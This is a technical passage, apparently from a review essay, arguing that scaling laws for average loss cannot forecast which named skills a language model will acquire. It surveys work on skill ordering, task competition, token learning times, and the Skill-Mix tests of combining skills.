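Averaging is only part of the problem, because even a theory built on separate skills depends on their frequencies and not on what they are. Suppose that in two corpora the share of predictions that use the k-th most common skill falls as k^-1.5. In the first corpus, arithmetic has rank 10 and chess has rank 1,000. In the second, they have swapped places, and nothing else has changed. If all skills are equally hard and a missing skill costs 1 nat, the quantization model gives these results:

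| | First corpus | Second corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for parameters | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reducible loss of a model with 100 skills | 0.076 nats | 0.076 nats |
| Can that model do arithmetic? | Yes | No |
| Can it play chess? | No | Yes |

Learning arithmetic takes 100 times as many parameters and 1,000 times as much data with the second corpus as with the first. Yet both corpora have the same exponents and coefficients, so even perfect measurements of the loss at every model size would not distinguish them.

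If chess takes more parameters than arithmetic, the swap shifts the loss curve slightly. It does not change the exponent, which depends on how the frequencies fall along the whole list, and rearranging a few entries does not affect that. Even deleting arithmetic from the first corpus and filling the gap with more of everything else would raise the reducible loss of a model with 100 skills by about 0.0006 nats, well within the usual variation between runs with different random starts.

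The prediction horizon theory has a similar symmetry. Suppose a fixed code replaces every token in a corpus with another, so that "cat" becomes "seven" throughout. The entropies and the strengths of the correlations stay the same, so the predicted exponent does too. A network trained on the coded corpus, starting from random token vectors, would have the same loss curve apart from random variation. It would acquire the same abilities in the coded language, but a tester who wrote to it in plain English would find none of them.

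### Running the derivation backwards

Several mechanisms can produce the same exponent, so a measured exponent is not enough to work out the properties of the data that produced it. The Chinchilla parameter exponent of 0.34 could come from a data manifold of dimension 12, with abilities improving gradually. It could also come from skills whose frequencies fall with rank k as k^-1.34, with abilities appearing abruptly and the most common first. The laws for width and depth give about the same exponent, 1/3, and imply no order of learning.

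We cannot infer the skills from the exponent if it hardly varies with the corpus, as Liu and Gore argue, or with the task, as in the class-merging experiment. Even an exponent that depends strongly on the data is a single number with limited precision. With a standard error of 0.02, we can distinguish only about five values within the range of published Chinchilla data exponents, which is too few to identify one of the more than 3.6 million possible rankings of just ten skills.

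### The second-order argument

Some researchers offer a more general explanation, that scaling exponents reflect only the second-order statistics of the data. These are variances and the correlations between pairs of quantities, such as two pixels or two tokens. The argument has four steps:

1. Natural data have power-law spectra. In photographs, for example, variance falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency, whatever the photograph shows.
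2. In the random-feature model, such a spectrum is enough to make the loss fall as a power law, even though the features never change.
3. The spectrum is a power law because the data lie on a manifold of low dimension, so the exponent of 4/d describes the same fact in geometric terms.
4. Data with the right spectrum but no deeper structure would therefore give the same loss curve, and a model trained on them would have no abilities that anyone would call intelligent. Abilities must come from structure that the exponent does not reflect.

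The second step is correct for the linear model of Maloney and colleagues with its random teacher. The third is wrong as a general claim, because the covariance does not determine the dimension. Points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 have the same covariance matrix as points spread evenly over a filled disc of radius √2, with a variance of 1/2 in each direction and no correlation between the two directions. But the circle has dimension 1, so 4/d is 4, while the disc has dimension 2, so 4/d is 2.

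The claim that only second-order statistics matter loses most of its content if the relevant covariance is that of the network's features. A defender could choose this reading because the feature covariance does differ between the circle and the disc. But the features are nonlinear functions of the input, so statistics of any order can enter through them. For example, the variance of the feature x^2 depends on the average of x^4, which is a fourth-order statistic of the data.

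The entropy-based derivation does not fit the claim either. Its correlation exponent, b, is a second-order statistic, but its entropy exponent, g, depends on how all the tokens in a context jointly constrain the next one. For example, one text could consist of random digits in groups of three, and another could be the same except that the third digit of each group is the last digit of the sum of the first two. Any two digits are independent in both texts, so the texts have identical second-order statistics. But for a model that can tell where each group starts, the lowest possible loss is 2.30 nats per digit on the first text and 1.54 on the second.

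The parity experiments provide another example, this time for the loss curve rather than the floor. Their correct answers are uncorrelated with every input bit, so replacing all the answers with coin tosses would leave every variance and covariance unchanged. The loss fell as a power law with the real answers, but with coin tosses a network would have nothing to learn, and its loss on new examples would never fall below the starting level of 0.69 nats.

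Superposition is a more direct counterexample, because the exponent can change while the data stay the same. In the toy model, a feature's variance is roughly proportional to its frequency, so the second-order argument gives the right exponent under weak superposition. But changing only the weight decay can produce strong superposition, where the exponent stays near 1 for most spectra. The softmax exponent does not need a power-law spectrum either.

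So the premise does not hold for all exponents. The conclusion that a power law does not account for a model's abilities still holds, because the relabelling argument supports it without assuming anything about second-order statistics.

A theory loses the information about skills when it reduces the data to one number, whichever statistics it starts from. Some modest skills, such as expecting "the" after "of", depend only on correlations between pairs of tokens. An exponent calculated from those correlations still does not identify any skill, and neither does one calculated from entropies, which involve statistics of every order.

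### Models with equal loss

These arguments are about models trained on different data. Developers more often compare models trained on the same data, and the results of two sets of experiments seem to conflict on whether such models have equal skill when they have equal loss.

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) found that models with the same pre-training loss can differ in how well they do on other tasks. The Stanford group, which is separate from the one that studied superposition, trained models of up to 730 million parameters to fill in hidden tokens in artificial text. Some of the text came from a random grammar and some from OPT, an existing language model, so the researchers could calculate the lowest achievable loss. They then tested how well each model's features supported a further task, such as identifying the grammatical symbol behind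 part of a sentence.

Three comparisons showed different results at nearly the same loss:

- Accuracy on the further task kept rising after the loss had stopped improving.
- Larger models did better than smaller ones.
- Ordinary models did better than models trained with an extra objective, which the researchers had designed to spoil later performance without raising the loss.

Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to the training algorithm. They prove that, among solutions with the lowest loss, stochastic gradient descent favours flat ones, whose loss changes little when the parameters change slightly. In their experiments, flatter models also did better on the further tasks. As an extreme case, they considered a look-up table whose features are the true probabilities of the hidden tokens. The table has the lowest possible loss, but a simple classifier learned more from the features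 of trained models than from the table's.

More recent work supports using loss as a guide to downstream performance. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on other datasets and on downstream tasks. They found that the relation depended mainly on the pretraining data. Model size, optimizer settings, the tokenizer and the choice between a transformer and Mamba had little effect.

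In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) turn this finding into a working rule that models pretrained on the same data have equal capabilities if they have equal perplexity. They assume the rule without trying to prove it, but they checked it on two transformer designs that differ in where they normalize activations. On several easy benchmarks, including a set of school science questions, accuracy followed the same curve against loss for both designs. The models had at most 134 million parameters, so the check covers only skills that very small models can show.

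The difference in results is better explained by how close the models were to the loss floor than by the fixed corpus, since the Stanford group also kept the corpus fixed within each comparison. Suppose accuracy depends mainly on loss, but a few percentage points depend on how the model was trained. Those points would look like scatter around a common curve among models with losses between 3 and 4 nats, but would account for nearly all the difference in accuracy among models within 0.01 nats of the floor. Language models trained on real text are not known to be anywhere near that close.

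The two sets of experiments may also have measured different things. Two models at the loss floor give the same probabilities on any text like their training data, so they would answer any question posed in such text identically. Liu and colleagues measured how useful the models' features were for further training. Models with equal loss can therefore be equally skilled at first but differ after further training, which matters because developers now train their models extensively with reinforcement learning.

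The example of arithmetic and chess shows why the rule needs a fixed corpus. If networks learn common skills first, every network trained on the first corpus can do arithmetic once its reducible loss is below 0.236 nats, whatever its architecture. For the second corpus, the threshold is 0.024 nats. Networks trained on the same corpus have equal skill when they have equal loss, but the curve relating loss to skill differs between the two corpora.

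Forecasting a skill therefore requires two curves. The first relates loss to model size or data, and the theories in the table try to derive its exponent. The second relates the skill to the loss, and researchers have to measure it separately for each skill and corpus. They cannot do so until some models have begun to show the skill. The second curve is not always simple. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably, and they point to other tasks on which performance emerges suddenly or gets worse with scale.

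Keeping the corpus fixed also excludes much of what has improved models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training recipes and public corpora from each year between 2019 and 2025. They ranked the resulting models by benchmarks rather than loss because the corpora differed. At their largest compute budget, which was still small by industry standards, six years of better data improved models as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while better recipes over the same period improved them as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

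### The acceleration of 2026

The losses that Pachocki published in November 2026 show how little an average reveals about particular skills. They cover 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation organization METR, found a roughly sevenfold speed-up in these losses, starting in February 2026. Its size is uncertain, and Techkoll's Swedish article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

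overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 40% to 47%. Many different changes could add up to that drop. All tokens might have become slightly more predictable, or the loss might have fallen by 3 nats on 5% of tokens and stayed the same on the rest.

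The test set does not measure mathematical research, and the connection between that ability and a loss of 0.76 was observed only after the fact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but it is impossible to tell from those numbers which capabilities will appear.

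The loss also doesn't track broader capabilities. Mowshowitz points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that period to later training stages and reasoning. When the loss then began to fall quickly, two indices that combine many benchmarks, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch AI, showed no matching break in trend. According to Techkoll, METR researchers tentatively suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that improving this ability can raise benchmark scores while the loss changes little.

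The timing of the break is also hard to interpret. Mowshowitz notes that a change of tokenizer may have distorted the curve. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, though he doubts that it is. Anthropic's losses also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but Techkoll reports that the change is less clear and that the two companies' curves are not directly comparable.

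A change of exponent is only one possible cause of lower losses. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of date. Without that plot, outsiders cannot tell whether the company found a steeper scaling law, lowered the coefficient or used more compute.

Tests of individual tasks reveal more about a model's skills than a scaling exponent does. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's November results, models kept improving at long tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, but were weaker at tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may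 explain part of the gap between the two kinds of task, because it is easiest to apply when a computer can check the answer. The pretraining loss would be the same with or without this gap.

### When an average is enough

A law for the average loss can be correct and useful without tracking individual skills, just as a thermometer can be accurate and useful without measuring the speed of any one molecule.

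This defence works for questions about the average, such as how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data, and for comparing two architectures on the same corpus. Lourie and colleagues argue that a researcher who wants a better model but does not need to predict its capabilities can rely on loss. If one design reaches every loss with less compute, it also reaches every capability with less compute, as long as the data stay the same. Raschka finds it fascinating how well published losses still track perceived performance, even across models trained on different data.

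The defence is weaker when the question is about one skill. For a gas in equilibrium, physicists can use the temperature and the mass of the molecules to calculate the distribution of molecular speeds, and from that the number of molecules fast enough to take part in a chemical reaction, even if they are very rare. The quantization model is the closest counterpart in scaling theory, but it can give the set of skills at a given loss only if the skills and their frequencies are already listed. Differences between skills also matter in a way that differences between molecules of the same gas do not, since it matters a great deal whether a model next learns to play chess or to write malware.

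The difference matters in practice for a proposal in Pachocki's post. As Kaplan describes it, AI developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss restrains capabilities only if the relation between the two is stable. According to Lorica's summary, one of Anthropic's objections is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning.

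In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how quickly the relation between perplexity and ability changes over time. The perplexity of the base model and the release date together explained 90% of the variation in the scores of 19 reasoning models on Epoch AI's index. But at a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the scores of the best open models rose. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a limit on how low perplexity can go would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so models would keep gaining abilities.

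## What would have to be added to predict skills

A forecast of skills needs a separate loss curve for each task. Suppose the loss on task t falls as F_t + C_t × x^(-α_t), where x is model size or the amount of data, and a model counts as having the skill once this loss drops below a threshold ε. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) solves for the scale at which that happens:

x_t = (C_t / (ε - F_t))^(1/α_t).

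The order of two skills can change because their exponents, coefficients or floors differ. With α_t = 0.25, doubling a task's coefficient delays the skill sixteenfold, and so does raising its floor from zero to half the threshold. The theories of scaling derive at most an exponent, usually for the average loss, so each needs some further information about individual tasks:

| Derivation | Smallest addition | Can researchers measure it before training? |
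|---|---|---|
| Random features | How much each task depends on each direction of the spectrum | Yes for fixed features, no for learned ones |
| Data manifold | A dimension, a coefficient and a share of the parameters for each domain | Only roughly, from smaller trained models |
| Superposition | The interference affecting each rare feature | Frequencies yes, overlaps no |
| Softmax | The tokens on which the model still ranks a wrong answer first | No |
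| Similar layers | The number of successive steps in each task | Only for tasks with a known procedure |
| Prediction horizon | The length of context each task needs | Yes, with the help of an existing model |
| Discrete skills | The difficulty and prerequisites of each skill | Partly, from small training runs |

The variance-limited exponent of 1 is not in the table because it describes random variation between training runs, and adding a list of tasks would not make it possible to predict skills from it.

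### Tasks on a spectrum and in domains

The random-feature model needs the least extra work, because its formula already gives the share captured of each direction. For a task that depends only on direction 500, learning happens at around 500 features. With α = 0.5, a model with 500 features captures 21% of the direction, one with about 1,200 captures half, and one with about 5,200 captures 90%. When features are plentiful and data is scarce, the number of training examples plays a similar role. If a task depends on many directions, its loss is the sum of what the model misses along each of them.

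For a model with fixed features, a researcher could compute the spectrum from unlabelled data, then use a few thousand solved examples of a task to estimate how much the task depends on each direction. In a language model, training changes the features, so a task's position on the initial spectrum may be little help in predicting when the model learns it. The parity tasks are an extreme case, since networks learn them even though they have no position on the spectrum of the inputs.

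In the manifold theory, the scale at which a domain's loss reaches a threshold ε grows as (C/ε)^(d/4), where d is the domain's dimension and C its coefficient. If d is 20, a twofold error in C changes the forecast 32-fold. Researchers could estimate both d and C from smaller models, but estimates of d for text vary too much with the choice of passages for a forecast this sensitive. They would also need to know how many parameters the network devotes to each domain, which depends on what else is in the training data.

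### Competition from common tasks

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) worked out how tasks divide up a network of limited width. Their toy model learns several regression tasks at once. Task k makes up a fraction π_k of the data, and its j-th direction has variance λ_kj. Keeping that direction lowers the average loss by π_k × λ_kj, which they call its utility. The best network of width N keeps the N directions with the highest utility.

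Suppose a common task is 100 times as frequent as a rare one, and in both tasks the variance along the jth direction falls as 1/j^2. The rare task's first direction then has the same utility as the common task's tenth, and its second has the same utility as the common task's twentieth. A network needs a width of about 11 to keep one direction of the rare task and about 110 to keep ten. The prediction therefore depends on each task's frequency and also on its structure, which the quantization model leaves out.

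If a network is too narrow, more data does not enable it to learn rare tasks. Each batch with rare examples moves the network towards the rare direction, but updates from common tasks then move it back, because using the same space for a common direction lowers the average loss more. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplying all the missing examples in one batch, which left the task's overall frequency unchanged. Before the next such batch arrived, narrow networks lost what they had learned, while wide networks kept enough of it to build on.

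They then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted two artificial tasks. In each task, two tokens from a random set of 100 determine a third. One task uses the tokens' places in a hidden order, and the other uses modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. They used half of the 10,000 possible pairs for training and the other half for testing, so a model could not pass the test by memorizing pairs.

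The tasks appeared at frequencies ranging from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches, and only the larger models learned the rarer versions. The spacing of examples also mattered. A model that received 100 examples every 100 batches had a higher loss on the task than one that received a single example in every batch, although the total was the same. A forecast based on frequency alone would give both models the same predicted loss.

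In the 20-million-parameter model, the updates from ordinary text often pointed partly along the direction the inserted task needed, with an average cosine of 0.10 and a spread of 0.09. In the billion-parameter model, the average was close to zero and the spread was 0.02. This supports the proposed mechanism, though the toy model matches the language models only qualitatively. Huang and colleagues varied only the frequency of the inserted tasks, because they had no good way to define the complexity of a natural task.

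Their calculation also covers only part of what the superposition theory needs. In the toy model, the tasks occupy perpendicular directions, and the network either keeps a direction or drops it, much as in weak superposition. Under strong superposition, the error on a rare feature depends on how much its vector overlaps with the vectors of features active at the same time. Before training, researchers with a list of features could count which ones occur together, but the overlaps between their vectors form during training.

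### Context length and the timing of tokens

To predict skills from the prediction horizon, one would sort tasks by how far back in the text a model has to look. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, measured something close to this for single tokens. In more than 110 runs, they trained models of up to 6 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens and recorded the loss on individual held-out tokens. They fitted an S-shaped drop between two plateaus to each token's loss curve and took the midpoint of the drop as the token's learning time.

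When Wang and colleagues lined up the drops in loss at their midpoints, the average shape was nearly the same for early and late tokens. The midpoints followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. The slope of the average loss should therefore depend mainly on how many tokens are near their midpoint. They rebuilt the slope from the midpoints and one shared shape, and the result closely matched the measured slope whether they varied training steps, dataset size or model size.

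They also measured, for each token, the shortest context that gives 90% of the full-context performance. Tokens that needed longer contexts were learned later on average, and this trend continued for contexts longer than 256 tokens. Frequent tokens were learned before rare ones. Books, papers and general web text were learned before mathematics, and code was learned last. For every kind of text, the median size of the drop was within 5% of the overall median, so the kinds differed mainly in when the drops occurred.

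Sorting skills by context length therefore predicts the average order in which they are learned. But Wang and colleagues plot learning time against one factor at a time, so their plots don't show how much context length adds to the prediction once frequency is known. Code might be learned late because it needs long contexts, because it is less common in their corpus, or because it is hard.

The evidence for steps also has two weaknesses. Fitting one S-shaped curve per token assumes a single main drop in loss, but Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens in the Pythia models improved at several model sizes. And because the learning times come from the same losses they are used to reconstruct, the close match shows that the decomposition is consistent but doesn't show that it can forecast anything.

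An experiment on the training data gives better evidence that learning times are useful. After training a reference model, Wang and colleagues picked out text with many tokens due to be learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. When a model was trained on more of this text during those steps, its validation loss fell 11% faster. However, they had to train the reference model first to know which text to pick.

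### Difficulty and prerequisites

Wang's team also trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common. It learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last, whereas a theory based on frequency would predict no order. The average loss fell in nearly a straight line rather than as a power law, so the mix of difficulties also affected the shape of the curve.

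The quantization model would need the difficulty of every skill and a list of which skills depend on which. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) treats frequency, competition between tasks and prerequisites as rival explanations of the order in which skills are learned, though all three could operate at once. For the parity tasks, Nam and colleagues measured difficulty by training a network on one skill alone. Prerequisites take more work to measure. Under one definition, skill A is a prerequisite of skill B if learning A reduces the training needed for B. Checking this directly for 91 tasks would mean testing 8,190 ordered pairs.

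An easier approach is to build tasks whose parts are known. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, designed 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite ones. One composite task is to translate "hola" into English and spell the result backwards. Their implicit curriculum hypothesis is that models acquire skills in a stable order, with composite skills after their parts.

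They tested ten open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 points during training. A skill counted as acquired at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%. They then compared the order in which each pair of models acquired the skills, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 across the 45 pairs, with a mean of 0.81. Copying came first, most simple string operations came early, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. Even Amber and Crystal, two models trained on very different mixtures of prose and code, had a correlation of 0.87.

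The agreement depends on how one defines acquisition. When the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score, the mean correlation fell to about 0.5, and for some pairs it was below 0.1. Liu and colleagues point out that a weak model can reach half of a poor best score very early while still being bad at the task. Fixed thresholds make more sense for forecasting skills, but they may overstate the agreement a little because all the tasks a model never learns are tied for last.

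The cause of the shared order is also unclear. Simple tasks may be frequent in every corpus and hard ones rare, which would explain much of the order. *Coupled Scaling*, which reanalyses published records of this kind, warns that they do not control for difficulty, question format or how much relevant text each model was trained on.

In 54 of 76 cases, composite tasks emerged after their parts or at the same checkpoint. In 19 cases a composite emerged before one of its parts, and in 3 cases, all of which involved picking out the first letter, it emerged before both. A task designer's list of parts is therefore an imperfect guide to what a model has to learn first.

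Liu and colleagues predicted how accuracy on a composite task would develop over training, without testing the model on that task at each checkpoint. For every task, they averaged the model's internal activations over prompts it answered correctly. They then predicted the learning curve of a held-out task from the curves of tasks with similar activations. On average, the predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model, with typical errors of 7 to 20 percentage points. When they predicted from simple tasks alone, the error grew by 13.5 points.

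This method reconstructs a learning curve after the fact. It needs the learning curves of other tasks in the same model, and activations from a model that can already do the task in question, so it cannot forecast a skill that no model has yet.

### From the loss to combinations of skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) assume the scaling law and work out what a falling loss implies for skills, rather than deriving the law from skills.

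The theory uses a graph with skills on one side and short pieces of text on the other. Each text is connected to the k randomly drawn skills needed to understand it. Multiple-choice questions test whether the model has understood the text. In Terry Winograd's example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", and the question is who feared it. A model that assigns equal probability to the two groups has a loss of 0.69 nats, all of it reducible because any adult can answer the question. The theory's main assumption is that the average loss on such questions closely tracks the reducible loss on ordinary text.

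A model's competence on a skill is the share of texts needing that skill on which it answers correctly. If a serious mistake adds at least half a nat of loss and the average loss per text is δ, the model makes serious mistakes on at most a fraction θ = 2δ of the texts. But these mistakes could be concentrated on a few skills, and the theory doesn't determine how they are distributed across skills.

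The random links limit the concentration. Every faulty text counts against k skills at once, so many faulty texts cannot all belong to the same small group of skills. At least a fraction 1 - a of the skills have mistakes on no more than bθ of their texts, provided that

kθ × [q log(q/a) + (1 - q) log((1 - q)/(1 - a))] > H(θ), with q = ab.

H(θ) = -θ log θ - (1 - θ) log(1 - θ) measures the number of ways to choose the faulty texts. The left side measures how unlikely random links are to tie one such choice so closely to a fraction a of the skills. If θ is 10% and each text needs 8 skills, at least 80% of the skills have mistakes on no more than about 31% of their texts. If each text needs 16 skills, the limit falls to about 24%. Arora and Goyal infer that complex text should teach skills more effectively than simple text, if both follow the same scaling law.

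The result extends to combinations of skills. If the texts are joined at random into pairs, each pair has twice the loss of a single text. When the reducible loss halves, the limit on the share of faulty pairs is therefore the same as the earlier limit on the share of faulty texts. Each pair of texts also contains k random pairs of skills, so the theorem gives the same guarantee for pairs of skills as it gave for single skills before the loss halved. If a tenfold increase in both model size and data halves the loss, a hundredfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of four skills, and a thousandfold increase extends it to groups of eight.

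With 10,000 skills there are about 10^32 ordered groups of eight. Even a corpus of 10 trillion tokens can contain only a tiny fraction of them, so a model that is competent on most groups must handle combinations that are not in its training data.

Arora and Goyal treat skills as unnamed nodes in a graph, so their theory needs no list of skills but cannot predict any particular one. As with the relabelled corpora, swapping "arithmetic" and "chess" leaves every formula unchanged. The guarantee also allows large gaps. If each text needs 8 of 10,000 equally common skills, a model could fail on every text that involves any of 130 particular skills and still make mistakes on only 10% of texts. Those 130 might include the ones a regulator cares about. Real corpora also contain different kinds of text, such as news, science and code, and Arora and Goyal write that their theory cannot predict how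 fast the loss falls within each.

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) adds levels of skill to this kind of graph, so that advanced skills build on basic ones. Two skills of the same level are linked if the model has learned them from a shared text, and the model can combine several skills if a chain of links connects them. Once the nodes in a large random graph have more than one link on average, a sizeable share of them form a single connected group. With an average of 1.5 links per skill, the chance that five given skills are all in this group is about 7%. With 3 links, it is about 74%. Combined abilities can therefore appear quite suddenly, but the nodes still don't correspond to specific, named skills.

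### The Skill-Mix test

To test whether models can combine skills, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, had to give the nodes names. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (the inference from "if P then Q" and P to Q), and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. The test picks k skills and a topic at random and asks for a passage of at most k - 1 sentences that uses them all. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the researchers spot-checked its grades. The table gives the share of combinations for which the best of three answers got full marks:

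| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5% | 0% | 0% | | |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 22% | 5% | 2% | | |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |

Stronger models combined more skills, as the theory suggests, but the results don't show the predicted doubling. LLaMA-2 70B has ten times as many parameters as the 7B model, yet it did worse with four skills than the 7B model did with two. This doesn't refute Arora and Goyal's theory, because the LLaMA-2 models share the same training data, so only the parameters grew and not the data. The theory also concerns answering questions about text, while Skill-Mix tests writing new text.

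The test provides better evidence on unseen combinations. In a stricter version, Yu and colleagues removed the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for skills that the answer mentioned by name. They estimated that the training data would contain an average of at most 0.07 texts per combination of a topic and five of the remaining skills, and at most 0.001 per combination with six. GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of the combinations with five skills and 8% of those with six. More than a third of its successes with five skills, and nearly all of those with six, must therefore have been new combinations. The estimate assumes that skills occur independently of one another, which the researchers verified only for pairs.

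Removing the common skills lowered GPT-4's success rate with five skills from 24% to 12%, but slightly raised its scores with two, three and four skills. A skill's frequency seems to matter most near the limit of what a model can do.

In the follow-up paper *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2 13B on about 14,000 short texts written by GPT-4, each showing one to three skills. The combinations in these texts used only literary and rhetorical skills. On combinations of three other skills, such as reasoning and common-sense physics, the model's success rate rose from 4% to 37%. Fine-tuning on texts with one skill each raised its success rate on single skills from 46% to 87%, but its success rate on combinations of three skills reached only 5%.

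Combining skills is therefore partly a separate ability, and a small amount of suitable data can improve it without making the model larger. Zhao and colleagues note that this goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, which covers skill combinations from the same distribution as the training data.

Newer models still lose some accuracy when they have to combine skills. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) tested eight commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the same kinds of question, both alone and within longer tasks that require several skills. Every model scored 4% to 10% lower on the longer tasks, and planning dropped the most. A theory that adds up separate skills would not predict this loss.

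### A standard for success

A theory predicts skills if, before a model is trained, it gives the order in which named skills will appear and the scale at which each will appear, and if its forecasts are better than forecasts from frequency alone. Each skill needs a fixed test and pass mark, because the order of learning changed a lot when Liu and colleagues used relative thresholds. Researchers could use smaller models to set the theory's constants, as long as they publish the forecasts before training the larger model.

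The frequency baseline starts from one skill whose threshold is known and assumes that a skill a tenth as common needs ten times as much data. Nam and colleagues' forecasts for five equally hard parity skills are no better than this baseline at predicting the order in which the skills are learned, because ranking the skills by frequency gives the same order.

A second baseline is to copy the order from an older model. With a mean correlation of 0.81 between models, copying would work well without any theory, provided that someone had already trained a model with those skills. It should fail when a change in the training data moves one skill ahead of another. A good experiment would therefore be to train two models on corpora that differ only in which of two tasks is more common. The theory should predict the new order from the data alone.

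Huang and colleagues' method of inserting tasks makes such experiments possible. A researcher could insert 20 tasks that differ in frequency, spacing, context length and number of steps, including several that are equally frequent. The baseline predicts a tie among the equally frequent tasks, so any order among them that the theory correctly predicts is evidence for the theory.

Natural skills are harder to test because even the baseline requires counting how often they occur. As Huang and colleagues point out, the same task can appear in ordinary text in many forms. To count the uses of long division in a corpus, someone would have to recognize it in recipes, bank statements and school exercises, and decide whether to include answers that don't show the steps.
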